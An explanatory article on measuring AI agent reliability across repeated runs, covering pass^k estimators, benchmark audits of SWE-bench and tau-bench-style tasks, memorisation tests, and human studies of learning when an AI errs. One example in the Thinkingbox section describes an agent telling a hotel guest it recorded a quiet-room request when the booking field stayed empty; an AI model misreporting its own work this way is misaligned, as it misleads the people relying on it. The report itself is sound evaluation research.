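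Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so the customer worded the same request differently from run to run. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, succeeded in 61.2% of its runs on the shop tasks, but its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight (pass^8) was only about 25%. On the 26 airline tasks that Princeton kept, GPT-5.5 averaged 79.5%, and its consistency score implies a pass^2 of about 73%.

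A benchmark that accepts only one correct outcome can create repeatable failures. Anthropic reports that on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. The benchmark counted it as a failure.

### Reading a pass^k curve

For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, this is:

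C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate is right on average because any k runs of a task all succeed with probability p^k. It needs at least k runs per task, and when k equals n, its average over all tasks is the share of tasks the agent solved every time.

Four agents that all average 50% have very different curves:

| Agent | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-subset | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
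| Mixed (three tasks always solved, three never, four at even odds) | 50% | 40% | 32.5% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| Success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 4.8% |
| Coin-flip | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.0001% |

The curve flattens at the share of tasks that the agent practically always solves, which is 30% for the mixed agent. The success rate that counts as "practically always" rises with k. A task with p = 0.92 has about an even chance of eight successes in a row, but the same chance of 20 in a row requires p = 0.97. If an agent has many tasks with p just below 1, its curve keeps falling slowly.

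The steepness of the curve is also useful, because dividing pass^8 by pass^7 gives the chance that the agent will solve a task again after solving it seven times in a row. For the agent with evenly spread success rates, that chance is 8/9, or 89%.

### Why raising the average to the power k gives the wrong answer

Raising GPT-4o's average to the eighth power gives 0.612^8, or 2%, when its actual pass^8 was about 25%. The shortcut assumes that every task is equally hard. If m is the average success rate, two lines show that it can never give too high a figure:

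p^k ≥ m^k + k × m^(k−1) × (p − m)

mean of p^k ≥ m^k

The first line holds because p^k curves upward, so it never goes below its tangent at m. The second line averages over all tasks, which removes the last term because p − m averages zero. By the same argument for failure rates, the chance of k failures in a row is at least (1 − m)^k, so the true pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − m)^k. The shortcut therefore understates how often an agent repeats its successes and overstates how much retries help.

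*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a guide for developers, defines pass^k with this shortcut. Its example is a flight-rebooking agent with a 70% success rate, for which it gives a pass^3 of 34.3% and a pass@3 of 97%. These figures hold only if every request is equally hard. An agent that always handled the same 70% of requests would score 70% on both.

However, if three customers send different requests, each drawn at random, the chance that the agent handles all three correctly is 0.7³, or 34.3%, whatever its ICC. An airline with thousands of customers would also fail about 30% of them whatever the agent's ICC. Pass^k helps show whether the same requests fail each time. If they do, the airline could send those requests to its staff, provided it could recognise them.

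### Thinkingbox: 20 runs of 507 business tasks

Thinkingbox is a Microsoft project that extends τ-bench's approach to five invented businesses: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Microsoft modelled the tasks on confidential support cases. The agent often has to ask a simulated user for missing details, and software then compares the final database with the expected one. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent says it has added the request, but the field in the booking record is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

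GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.36% of its runs. It solved 128 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, for a pass^20 of 25.25%. If all the tasks were equally hard, pass^20 would be about 0.02% (0.6536^20), and the agent would probably not have solved any task in all 20 runs. It also failed 45 tasks in all 20 runs. If it had a 65% chance of solving each task, the probability of failing a given task 20 times in a row would be less than one in a billion.

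These results come from the later version of *One Success Isn't Reliability*:

| Model | Average | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks solved in none | Approximate ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 | 0.55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 | 0.85 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 | 0.47 |

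The ICCs are worked back from the published confidence intervals for the averages, which are wider when success rates differ more between tasks.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average success rate, but Opus 5 had almost twice as many tasks that it solved on every run. After one success, Opus 5 solves the same task again about 94% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.4. After one failure, a retry succeeds about 13% of the time for Opus 5 and 29% for GPT-5.4, so retrying is more worthwhile with GPT-5.4.

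The paper's pass^20 figures can't be safely compared because they mix two formulas. For most models, the paper raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task solved 19 times out of 20 scores 0.36. The standard estimator scores that task zero. The paper uses the first formula because the standard one gives zero for so many hard tasks that it barely separates weak models. But Opus 5's published 47.53% is exactly 241 divided by 507, so it must come from the standard estimator, while GPT-5.4's 30.62% comes from the first formula, which gives higher scores.

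The gap between the two formulas' results shows how close an agent's curve is to flat. GPT-5.4's gap is so large that it must have narrowly failed to pass every run on at least about 75 tasks, so its curve is still falling at k = 20. GPT-6 Astra's published figure is only 1.3 points above the share of tasks it passed on every run, so its curve is almost flat.

Knowing which business a task comes from doesn't help much in predicting whether the best models will solve it. It would cut a forecaster's squared error by about 2% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for Opus 5, while knowing each task's success rate would cut it by 55% and 81%. Knowing the business would cut the error more, by about 18%, for the older Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 69% of its runs on shop tasks but only 8% on car insurance tasks.

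Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated user. In an audit of 19,390 of its messages, two AI judges flagged 6.3% for inventing or contradicting facts that mattered to the task. Human reviewers checked a sample of these flags and agreed with only about half. The judges flagged 24% of the messages in conversations with GPT-5.2, so the simulated user's errors may partly explain that model's mixed results.

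The results also depend on the test setup. Microsoft reports an average of 37.9% for Opus 4.6, but the later paper reports 32.1%. With 10,140 runs, chance would rarely move the average by more than about a point, so the setup or the tasks probably changed. An agent that fails a task 20 times out of 20 in one setup may sometimes succeed at it in another.

### Why computer-use agents are inconsistent

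Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs of several such agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and web tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so it succeeded on some runs and failed on others for about 42% of the tasks. The researchers tested three possible causes of this inconsistency, using three runs per task in each condition.

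Setting the temperature to 0 and using software that prevents server load from changing the model's output helped two small models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, solve a net 20 and 19 more tasks in all three runs. A small Qwen model solved a net 20 fewer. Even without this randomness, Qwen's average success rate was 29.3%, but it solved only 16.6% of tasks in all three runs (its pass^3), so small differences in the computer's state probably caused much of the remaining variation. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

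An ambiguous instruction may have several reasonable readings, but the agent passes the test only if it follows one of them in particular. If it chooses a different reading each time, its results will be mixed. If it always chooses the same wrong one, it will fail every time, like the agent that saved its scripts in the wrong folder. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the grading scripts to rewrite the instructions so that they stated what counted as success.

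They also gave agents up to five retries with the original instructions, either telling the agent only that it had failed or having a simulated user explain what was wrong.

| Model | Average, original | pass^3, original | Average, clarified | pass^3, clarified | pass^3, retries told only of failure | pass^3, retries with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 68.1% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
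| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 73.1% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 55.5% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one run with clear instructions did slightly better than up to five retries with no explanation. An agent can raise its pass^3 just by succeeding more often, so a better test of repeatability is the chance that two more runs succeed after a first success, which is pass^3 divided by the average success rate. Clarifying the instructions raised this chance from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude. For Kimi it stayed at about 70%, even though Kimi succeeded more often with clearer instructions.

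Real users may see smaller gains than these, because the rewritten instructions drew on the grading scripts and the simulated user also had access to the evaluation results. A real user would have to notice the failure first. But real users usually know what result they want and can state it before the first run with little effort.

**Changing plans.** An agent may also choose a different approach on each run. The researchers first had the three small models write one plan per task and follow it every time, with randomness still turned off (temperature 0). Compared with ordinary runs, Qwen hardly changed, while OpenCUA gained a net 23 consistently solved tasks and UI-TARS-1.5 gained 14. For those last two models, the fixed plan added little or nothing to the gains from temperature 0 alone.

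Plans based on earlier runs helped GPT-5 more. Starting from the clarified instructions, a model reviewed what had worked and failed in previous runs and wrote a plan for the next ones. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 61.8%, then to 65.1% after a second round. Kimi's rose from 38.2% to 43.5%, then fell to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then rose to 66.2%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude did worse because it often works by writing code, and the reviewing model didn't have access to all the changes the code made. The reviewing model also had information on which runs had succeeded. A user who wants to reuse a successful plan needs a reliable way to tell that it worked.

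### Longer tasks and different kinds of work

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents become less reliable as tasks get longer. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks, with three runs per task in each of two scaffolds. The tasks fell into four length bands, from at most five minutes of human work to at least two hours. With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate fell from 76.3% in the shortest band to 52.1% in the longest.

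The fall depended heavily on the kind of work. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for finished parts of a task, software engineering scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25, so human time is a poor measure for comparing different kinds of work.

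A falling average doesn't show that agents become less consistent. Khanal and colleagues define a "reliability decay curve" as pass^k at each task length, but the results they publish by length are averages and partial-credit scores. They also calculate a "variance amplification factor", which is the variance of success rates across longer tasks divided by the variance across shorter ones. This ratio is between 2.4 and 2.6 for the four strongest models and only 0.26 for the weakest. They interpret a high value as a sign that a model is capable but its results vary more from run to run on long tasks.

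But the factor compares tasks with each other, not runs of the same task, and the change in average success rate explains most of it. DeepSeek V3 averaged 93.3% on the shorter tasks and 83.2% on the longer ones. That alone raises the total variance, m(1 − m), by a factor of 2.2, close to the reported 2.5. For all ten models, the reported factor is within about 25% of what the averages predict. If the ICC had changed greatly with length, the reported and predicted factors would differ more, so there is little sign that failures become more or less repeatable on longer tasks.

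Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster than a constant risk of failure per step would predict. For example, Qwen3 30B averaged 75.8% on the shortest tasks. They raise this to the fourth power to predict 33% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, but the model averaged 22.2%. This calculation again treats all tasks as equally hard. The fourth power is also too low, because the longer tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones. The sixth power gives 19%, which is below the actual result. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the risk per step rises with task length.

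The kind of decision a task calls for can matter more than its length. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) applies τ-bench's all-runs test to analytical work in which an agent must choose whether to go ahead, divert or stop. On the tasks that called for diverting, 11 of the 13 agents scored 0% on pass^3, and the best, GPT-5.6-luna, scored 11%.

GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three runs on each of 18 tasks that called for diverting rather than going ahead, so its pass^3 and pass@3 were both 0. The pass@3 is the stronger evidence that it fails the same tasks every time. A pass^3 of 0 could also come from an agent that sometimes succeeds, since one with a 20% chance on every task would solve fewer than one in a hundred three times in a row. A user could avoid these failures by not giving the agent tasks that call for diverting, but recognising those tasks is part of the agent's job. On the 48 tasks where going ahead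 was right, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% and all three times on 31%.

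## Bug-fixing tasks run many times: chance, inability and faulty tests

An agent that fails a task in every run may be unable to do it, as GLM-5.3-Flash appears to be with tasks that call for diverting. But the task description or the tests may also be faulty, and rerunning the task can't show which explanation is right. Bug-fixing tasks are useful for telling these explanations apart because researchers have rerun them many times and also examined the tests.

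SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the code from before developers fixed the issue. The agent edits the code, and hidden tests check whether its edits, called a patch, fix the issue without breaking anything else.

### Steady scores can hide changing results

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on all 500 issues, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between a configuration's best and worst single-run score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't narrow it.

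An agent that scores two points higher than another in a single run may therefore be no better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a real two-point gain, and 36 to detect a one-point gain.

Scores vary this little because luck averages out over 500 issues. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each issue, its score would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points, so a steady score doesn't show that an agent solves the same issues each time. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench Lite, another set of issues from the same source. The agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7% in every run, but it solved 32.7% of the issues at least once. Judging by its pass@2, the share of issues solved at least once in two runs, the agent would fail on about a third of the issues it had solved in one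 run if it tried them again.

For two of their configurations, Bjarnason and colleagues report how many issues the agent solved at least once in five runs and how many it solved every time:

| | DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 in nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| Solved at least once in five runs | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| Solved in all five runs | 15.5% | 49.1% |
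| Mixed results | 37.4% | 27.1% |
| ICC | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.65 to 0.77 |

Each ICC is a range because it depends on how many of the mixed results split three to two and how many split four to one.

DeepSWE-preview's share of issues solved at least once is 37.4 points higher than its share solved in every run. The paper's introduction gives a smaller figure, 24.9 points, as the largest gap between the best and worst case, but that is how much Devstral-2's success rate in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 rises when the best of five runs is counted instead of a single run.

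The scaffold affected Devstral-2's score more than retries did. At temperature 0, the model averaged 63.8% in nano-agent and 35.4% in R2E-Gym, where five tries raised its score only to 60.3%.

Much stronger models also have failures that retries don't remove. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 81.5% on 202 coding tasks in 13 programming languages but left 10.9% unsolved after three attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, it would have left about 0.6% unsolved.

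Newer models also differ in how often they repeat a success. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives each model four runs at each of 69 long tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8% of its runs and Gemini 4 Argon in 10.1%, but Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once and Fable only 17. Fable succeeded in an average of 2.9 of the four runs on its 17 tasks, compared with 1.5 for Gemini on its 19.

### OpenAI's audit of 138 problems

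OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

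In 49 of these problems, the tests require details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working fix that calls the function something else fails.

In another 26 problems, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues in one change. The tests cover all three issues, but the benchmark's description covers only one. The remaining seven problems have other faults.

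The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited problems, not of the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. The 138 also include problems that o3 solved in some runs, so 59.4% is not the share of faulty problems among those it failed in every run.

Other estimates are lower. The research organisation Epoch AI had put the share of flawed problems at 5% to 10%, or at most 50 problems. METR (2026) asked maintainers of three of the projects to review patches that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues. The sample is small, so the true share of such issues could be higher, but it is unlikely to be above about 19%.

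The METR and OpenAI results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI looked for tests that *could* reject a correct patch, while METR looked for correct patches that the tests had rejected. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong. METR's maintainers were also strict, accepting only 68% of the original human fixes, even though the projects had adopted all of them.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after a similar audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones.

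### What each pattern of results can mean

Repeated runs sort tasks into those an agent always fails, always passes or sometimes passes. Each result has several possible causes, which a further check can separate:

| Result | Possible cause | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Always failed | Beyond the agent | It still fails when the description states everything the tests require |
| Always failed | Impossible as specified | It passes once someone adds the missing requirement |
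| Always failed | Wrongly graded | An engineer finds that the rejected patch does what the issue asks |
| Always passed | Memorised | It fails after someone renames the files and functions |
| Always passed | Weakly tested | The same patch fails a fuller set of tests |
| Mixed | Hard | Results still vary with a clear description and a stable environment |
| Mixed | Ambiguous | Results become steady once a sentence settles the meaning |
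| Mixed | Unstable environment | The same patch passes in some test runs and fails in others |

An agent that fails a task in every run may just be unlucky. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) points out that an agent with a 10% chance of success on a task has a 43% chance of failing eight runs in a row. If an agent fails 64 runs out of 64, its success rate on that task is unlikely to be above about 5%.

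Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many runs, the task is usually broken. This is a reasonable first guess for the best models on ordinary tasks, but not for weaker models. The small agents in *Contain, Conform, Compare* never solved 59% of the 263 tasks they attempted, and it would be surprising if most of those tasks were broken.

Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution and checking that it passes the tests. This catches tests that no solution can pass, but it would have missed the fault in the pylint task, because the original fix contains the function that the tests import. To find that fault, someone who has not seen the original fix has to write a second correct solution, or an engineer has to read the failed patch.

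Grading faults also occur outside programming. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. On hard questions where a model took nearly the same steps every time, the grader marked 52 of 61 results wrong. About 30% of those were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Mehta classed a question as hard if the models usually failed it, so faulty grading may have put some questions in that group.

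**Always passed.** OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested for memorisation by rewording the issue, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting the code near the bug, without changing what the program does. Success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models, and renaming lowered them the most. The same changes did not lower success on issues that arose after the models' release, so memorisation is a more likely explanation than unfamiliar names making the code harder to search.

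A weak test is easier to expose, because the patch that passed it only needs more testing. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of each project's own tests, not just those in the files the original fix had changed, and found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote new tests and rejected 19.8% of 11,041 passing patches, which lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

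New tests can also be too strict. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, 25 patches pass a database password to another program without first converting it to text. These patches fail the new test because it uses a password that isn't text, a case not mentioned in the paper's summary of the issue.

When an agent passes a task on some runs and fails it on others, the check that takes the least compute is for an unstable environment, because it doesn't require running the agent again. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) describes a filter that tests the reference solution three times in separate containers and drops the task if the results differ. Three runs catch only the most unstable tests. If a test fails at random 10% of the time, all three results will match 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

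An agent can also run out of time or memory in some runs and not in others. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers ran the tasks with far more time and memory than the tasks needed, then set limits that didn't affect the scores.

Task descriptions are often ambiguous, even when people wrote them for a benchmark and then reviewed them. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had underspecified descriptions. In one case, adding one sentence and an example would remove the ambiguity. If an agent's results still vary after such a correction, and the environment is stable, the task is probably just hard for that agent.

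### Which failures carry over to a user's own work

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every sound task in a benchmark, but a fifth of the tasks have faulty tests that reject all its solutions. Its average success rate is 64% and its ICC is 0.44. A user relying on these figures would expect a retry after a failure to succeed only 36% of the time and might give up on the task.

The user's own work doesn't have those tests. If the tasks are otherwise similar, the agent succeeds 80% of the time, its ICC is 0, and a retry after a failure also succeeds 80% of the time. A user who relied on the benchmark's list of failed tasks would avoid work that the agent can do.

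A missing requirement causes the same failure in real work only if something there depends on it. Suppose a user doesn't say what to call a new function. A fix that uses a name other than `get_annotation` will fail if the company's other code calls `get_annotation`, but any name will work if nothing depends on it.

Successes may not carry over either. An agent that remembers a fix to Django has no such help with a company's private code, and a patch that passes weak tests may still be wrong. METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches alongside human-written ones, without telling them which were which. After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were with human fixes, METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and others were poorly written. The newest model in the study was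 Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents couldn't revise their work after a review, so current agents working with feedback may do better.

A user can get more relevant evidence from issues that their own team has already fixed. The agent has probably never seen private code, and the people who fixed each issue can judge whether a different patch is also acceptable. Running the agent several times on each issue would then show which failures repeat by the user's own standard of success.

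## A game in which people learn when an AI errs

A record of an agent's successes and failures helps a user only if they can turn it into a rule about which tasks to hand over. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people do this with a simple AI. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labels each object as defective or not. The worker either accepts the label or presses a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer.

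A worker earns 4 cents for accepting a right label, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for computing. The delegation threshold is therefore 16 / (4 + 16), so accepting a label earns money on average only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

As Bansal explains in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), Marvin starts out right 80% of the time. A worker who accepts every label therefore breaks even on average, as does one who computes every answer. The game assigns the correct labels at random, so nobody can learn to spot defects. Workers can earn money only by learning which objects Marvin gets wrong, and they see the result of each decision immediately.

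### Learning to avoid small circles

An AI's *error boundary* separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. In the game, a rule about visible features such as size, colour and shape describes this boundary. Bansal and colleagues varied how many features the worker could see, how cleanly the rule separated errors from successes, and how simple the rule was. For example, "small circles" is one combination of two conditions, and "red squares or small circles" is more complex because it has two such combinations.

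In one session, Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. After accepting a wrong label for a small red circle, the worker began to compute the answer for small red circles, and later for all red circles. Marvin's failures on small blue circles then surprised the worker, who made several more wrong decisions. After another mistake on a small red circle, the worker computed the answer for every small circle, whatever its colour, and made no more mistakes. Far more of the mistakes came before round 45 than after it.

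If each of three features has two possible values, there are only eight kinds of object, so a worker with a perfect memory wouldn't need to find the rule. Accepting one label for each kind reveals the two that Marvin gets wrong, at a cost of 32 cents. With seven features there are 128 kinds, more than the 100 rounds in a game, so a worker has to generalise.

Workers earned less in the last 50 rounds when the boundary consisted of two combinations instead of one, and they generally earned less when objects had more visible features. If Marvin was right 80% of the time in every version, the most a worker could expect to earn in those rounds was $1.60 regardless of version, so the lower earnings suggest that workers learned less about when Marvin erred.

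But a longer rule can be easier to learn. When the number of features stayed the same, scores rose as a single combination gained more conditions. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. A rule that mentions every visible feature picks out just one kind of object, which a worker can remember without having to notice what small red circles and small blue ones have in common.

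### Errors on one side or both

To test the effect of noise, the researchers gave Marvin one chance of error on objects that fit the rule (the failing region) and another on objects outside it. They used four pairs of probabilities. The table works out what each pair meant for a worker, assuming that 20 of the 100 objects fall in the failing region:

| Chance of error outside the region | Chance of error inside | Average value of accepting outside | Average value of accepting inside | Marvin's accuracy | Best average score over 100 objects |
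|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +4 cents | −16 cents | 80% | $3.20 |
| 0 | 0.85 | +4 cents | −13 cents | 83% | $3.20 |
| 0 | 0.7 | +4 cents | −10 cents | 86% | $3.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | +1 cent | −13 cents | 71% | $0.80 |

In the first three conditions, errors occurred only inside the region, and the share of workers who made the right decision rose over time to 100%. In the last condition, errors occurred on both sides of the boundary, and the share stayed close to 50%.

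Noise here means that the visible features don't fully determine when Marvin errs. Marvin can use features that the worker can't see, such as a box's contents, so an error that looks random to the worker may recur every time Marvin judges the same object, as with the misplaced scripts. The experiment therefore tests whether people can learn to foresee failures, but it provides no evidence about whether those failures would recur on reruns.

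The two-sided result could mean that people can't learn a boundary when errors occur on both sides, but these workers also had much less to gain from learning it. The best policy in every condition is to accept labels outside the region and compute the answers inside it. With errors on both sides, workers who follow this policy earn an average of 80 cents over 100 objects, a quarter of what they would earn in the other conditions. A worker who computes every answer instead misses out on only those 80 cents.

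These figures depend on the size of the failing region. If the researchers instead kept Marvin's accuracy at 80% in every condition, the region would contain only about 7 of the 100 objects in the two-sided condition, and the best average score there would be 93 cents, compared with $2.86 to $3.20 in the other three conditions. Workers in the two-sided condition would also have had few chances to see what the failing objects had in common.

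Even a worker who has found the region may not be able to tell that accepting Marvin's labels outside it makes money. Marvin is right on 85% of those objects, only 5 points above the break-even rate, and the success rate a worker observes over 80 of them will typically be off by about 4 points. Earnings also depend heavily on luck. A worker who follows the best policy from the first round still has about an 8% chance of losing money over the whole game.

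The small reward can't be the whole explanation. Bansal also reports scores as a share of what the best policy would have earned, which adjusts for the lower maximum. That share fell as noise increased, and fell much more when errors occurred on both sides. But dividing by the maximum doesn't correct for the weaker incentive to learn, or for how hard it is to tell 85% from 80%.

A different payoff would separate these explanations better. If a wrong label cost 4 cents instead of 16, accepting would gain an average of 2.8 cents outside the region and lose 2.8 cents inside it. If workers still made the right decision only half the time, they would have failed to learn something clearly worth knowing.

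The measure of a right decision is also ambiguous when errors are random, because Bansal and colleagues describe it both as the correct decision and as the optimal action. If "correct" depends on whether Marvin's label turned out to be right, even the best policy would score only 85% in the two-sided condition. A group would score 50% if every worker accepted half the labels at random, or if half the workers accepted everything and the other half computed everything.

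The same ambiguity affects one of their observations about the condition with error rates of 0 and 0.7. In several rounds Marvin was right, but fewer than half the workers accepted its label. The researchers take this as a sign that noise makes it harder to trust Marvin. But if those objects were in the failing region, where Marvin is right only 30% of the time, the workers who didn't accept the label made the better choice.

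### How far the result carries over to agents

Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't making an effort, which left about 19. If half of them make the right decision in a round, the standard error for that round is about 11 percentage points. The trend over 100 rounds is more reliable than any single round, but it still comes from the same few workers.

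Removing people because of their scores also makes learning look easier than it was. If scores follow a normal distribution, cutting the lowest quarter raises the average by about 0.4 standard deviations, even if everyone was trying. Some of the people removed may have tried and never found the rule, so a figure of 100% means at most that everyone in the top three quarters by score learned it. This is less of a problem for the two-sided result, because workers made little progress even after the researchers removed the lowest scorers.

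Agents are also much harder to learn about than Marvin. A worker in the game makes 100 quick decisions about objects with a few clear features. An agent's user might see only a handful of results in a week and discover some failures much later. An agent's output may also be partly right, but workers in the game can only accept Marvin's answer or compute their own.

Even in the game's hardest condition, errors are easier to predict from the region an object is in than agents' failures are from the obvious features of their tasks. In the two-sided condition, knowing whether an object was in the failing region would remove 38% of a forecaster's squared error if the region held 20 objects, and about 20% if it held seven. For GPT-5, task length on METR's two-hour tasks and question level on GAIA each removed about 2% or less. An experienced user may notice better clues than length or level, but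 the game doesn't test whether people can find a useful feature among the many that a real task has.

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju ran a larger experiment with 611 people and excluded nobody after collecting the data (*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2024). Participants played farmers who used the sunshine, temperature and wind to predict how much water two crops needed. They studied 20 past rounds and made ten practice predictions with feedback. They then played ten paid rounds without feedback, in which they could delegate either prediction to an AI.

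In two versions of the experiment, the AI used the correct formula for both crops, so it erred only because the crops' needs varied randomly. In one version, it was off by up to 5 units every time. In the other, it was exactly right 80% of the time but could otherwise be off by as much as 27 units. The average error was nearly the same in both, and people could see nothing that signaled a large error in advance. Nobody could beat this AI in the long run, so the best policy was to delegate every prediction to it.

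Participants delegated far less than that. For the easier crop, they delegated 46% of predictions when the AI's errors were small and steady, and 52% when they were rare and large. For the harder crop, Erlei and colleagues found moderate evidence of the opposite, that participants delegated more when the errors were small and steady. They suggest that people were less confident in their own predictions when almost no prediction could be perfect. How much people use an AI can therefore depend on the size and frequency of its errors even when there is no boundary to learn.

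*Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors conference paper from July 2026, also treats a person's understanding of an AI's behaviour and the AI's accuracy as separate influences on team performance. It notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

### A less capable but more consistent teammate

With Bansal's payoffs, a less accurate AI can be worth more than a more accurate one. If an AI is right on 80% of objects and fails only on small circles, a worker who knows this earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. If another AI is right on 90% of objects but its errors are spread at random over all of them, accepting all its labels earns an average of only 2 cents per object, and experience can't raise that. The second AI would have to be 96% accurate to earn the worker as much as the first.

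The advantage appears only once the worker has learned the rule. Each wrong label the worker accepts while learning costs 16 cents, and making up that loss takes about 13 more objects. A user who expects to give an AI only a few tasks may therefore do better with the more accurate one.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) reached a similar view in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, through a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency. They suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable but complex one. They drew this lesson from their work without directly comparing two such AIs.

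In that study, people who already knew the strategy game StarCraft II defended a base with two groups of soldiers. They could hand control of one group to an AI. The researchers had designed the AI to fail in about a third of the attacks. One version failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. The AI's soldiers would then stop shooting and walk towards the enemy.

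This rule is as short as "small circles", since both combine two conditions. Yet Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement in understanding or performance until participants had seen explanations of the AI's actions. A clean, short rule isn't enough if people don't think to look at the features it uses. Few players would count their soldiers to see whether the number was odd, particularly during a fast game.

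Many participants came up with wrong explanations and held on to them. Some decided after a few failures that the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it again. Others described it as overwhelmed or scared of big enemies. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way.

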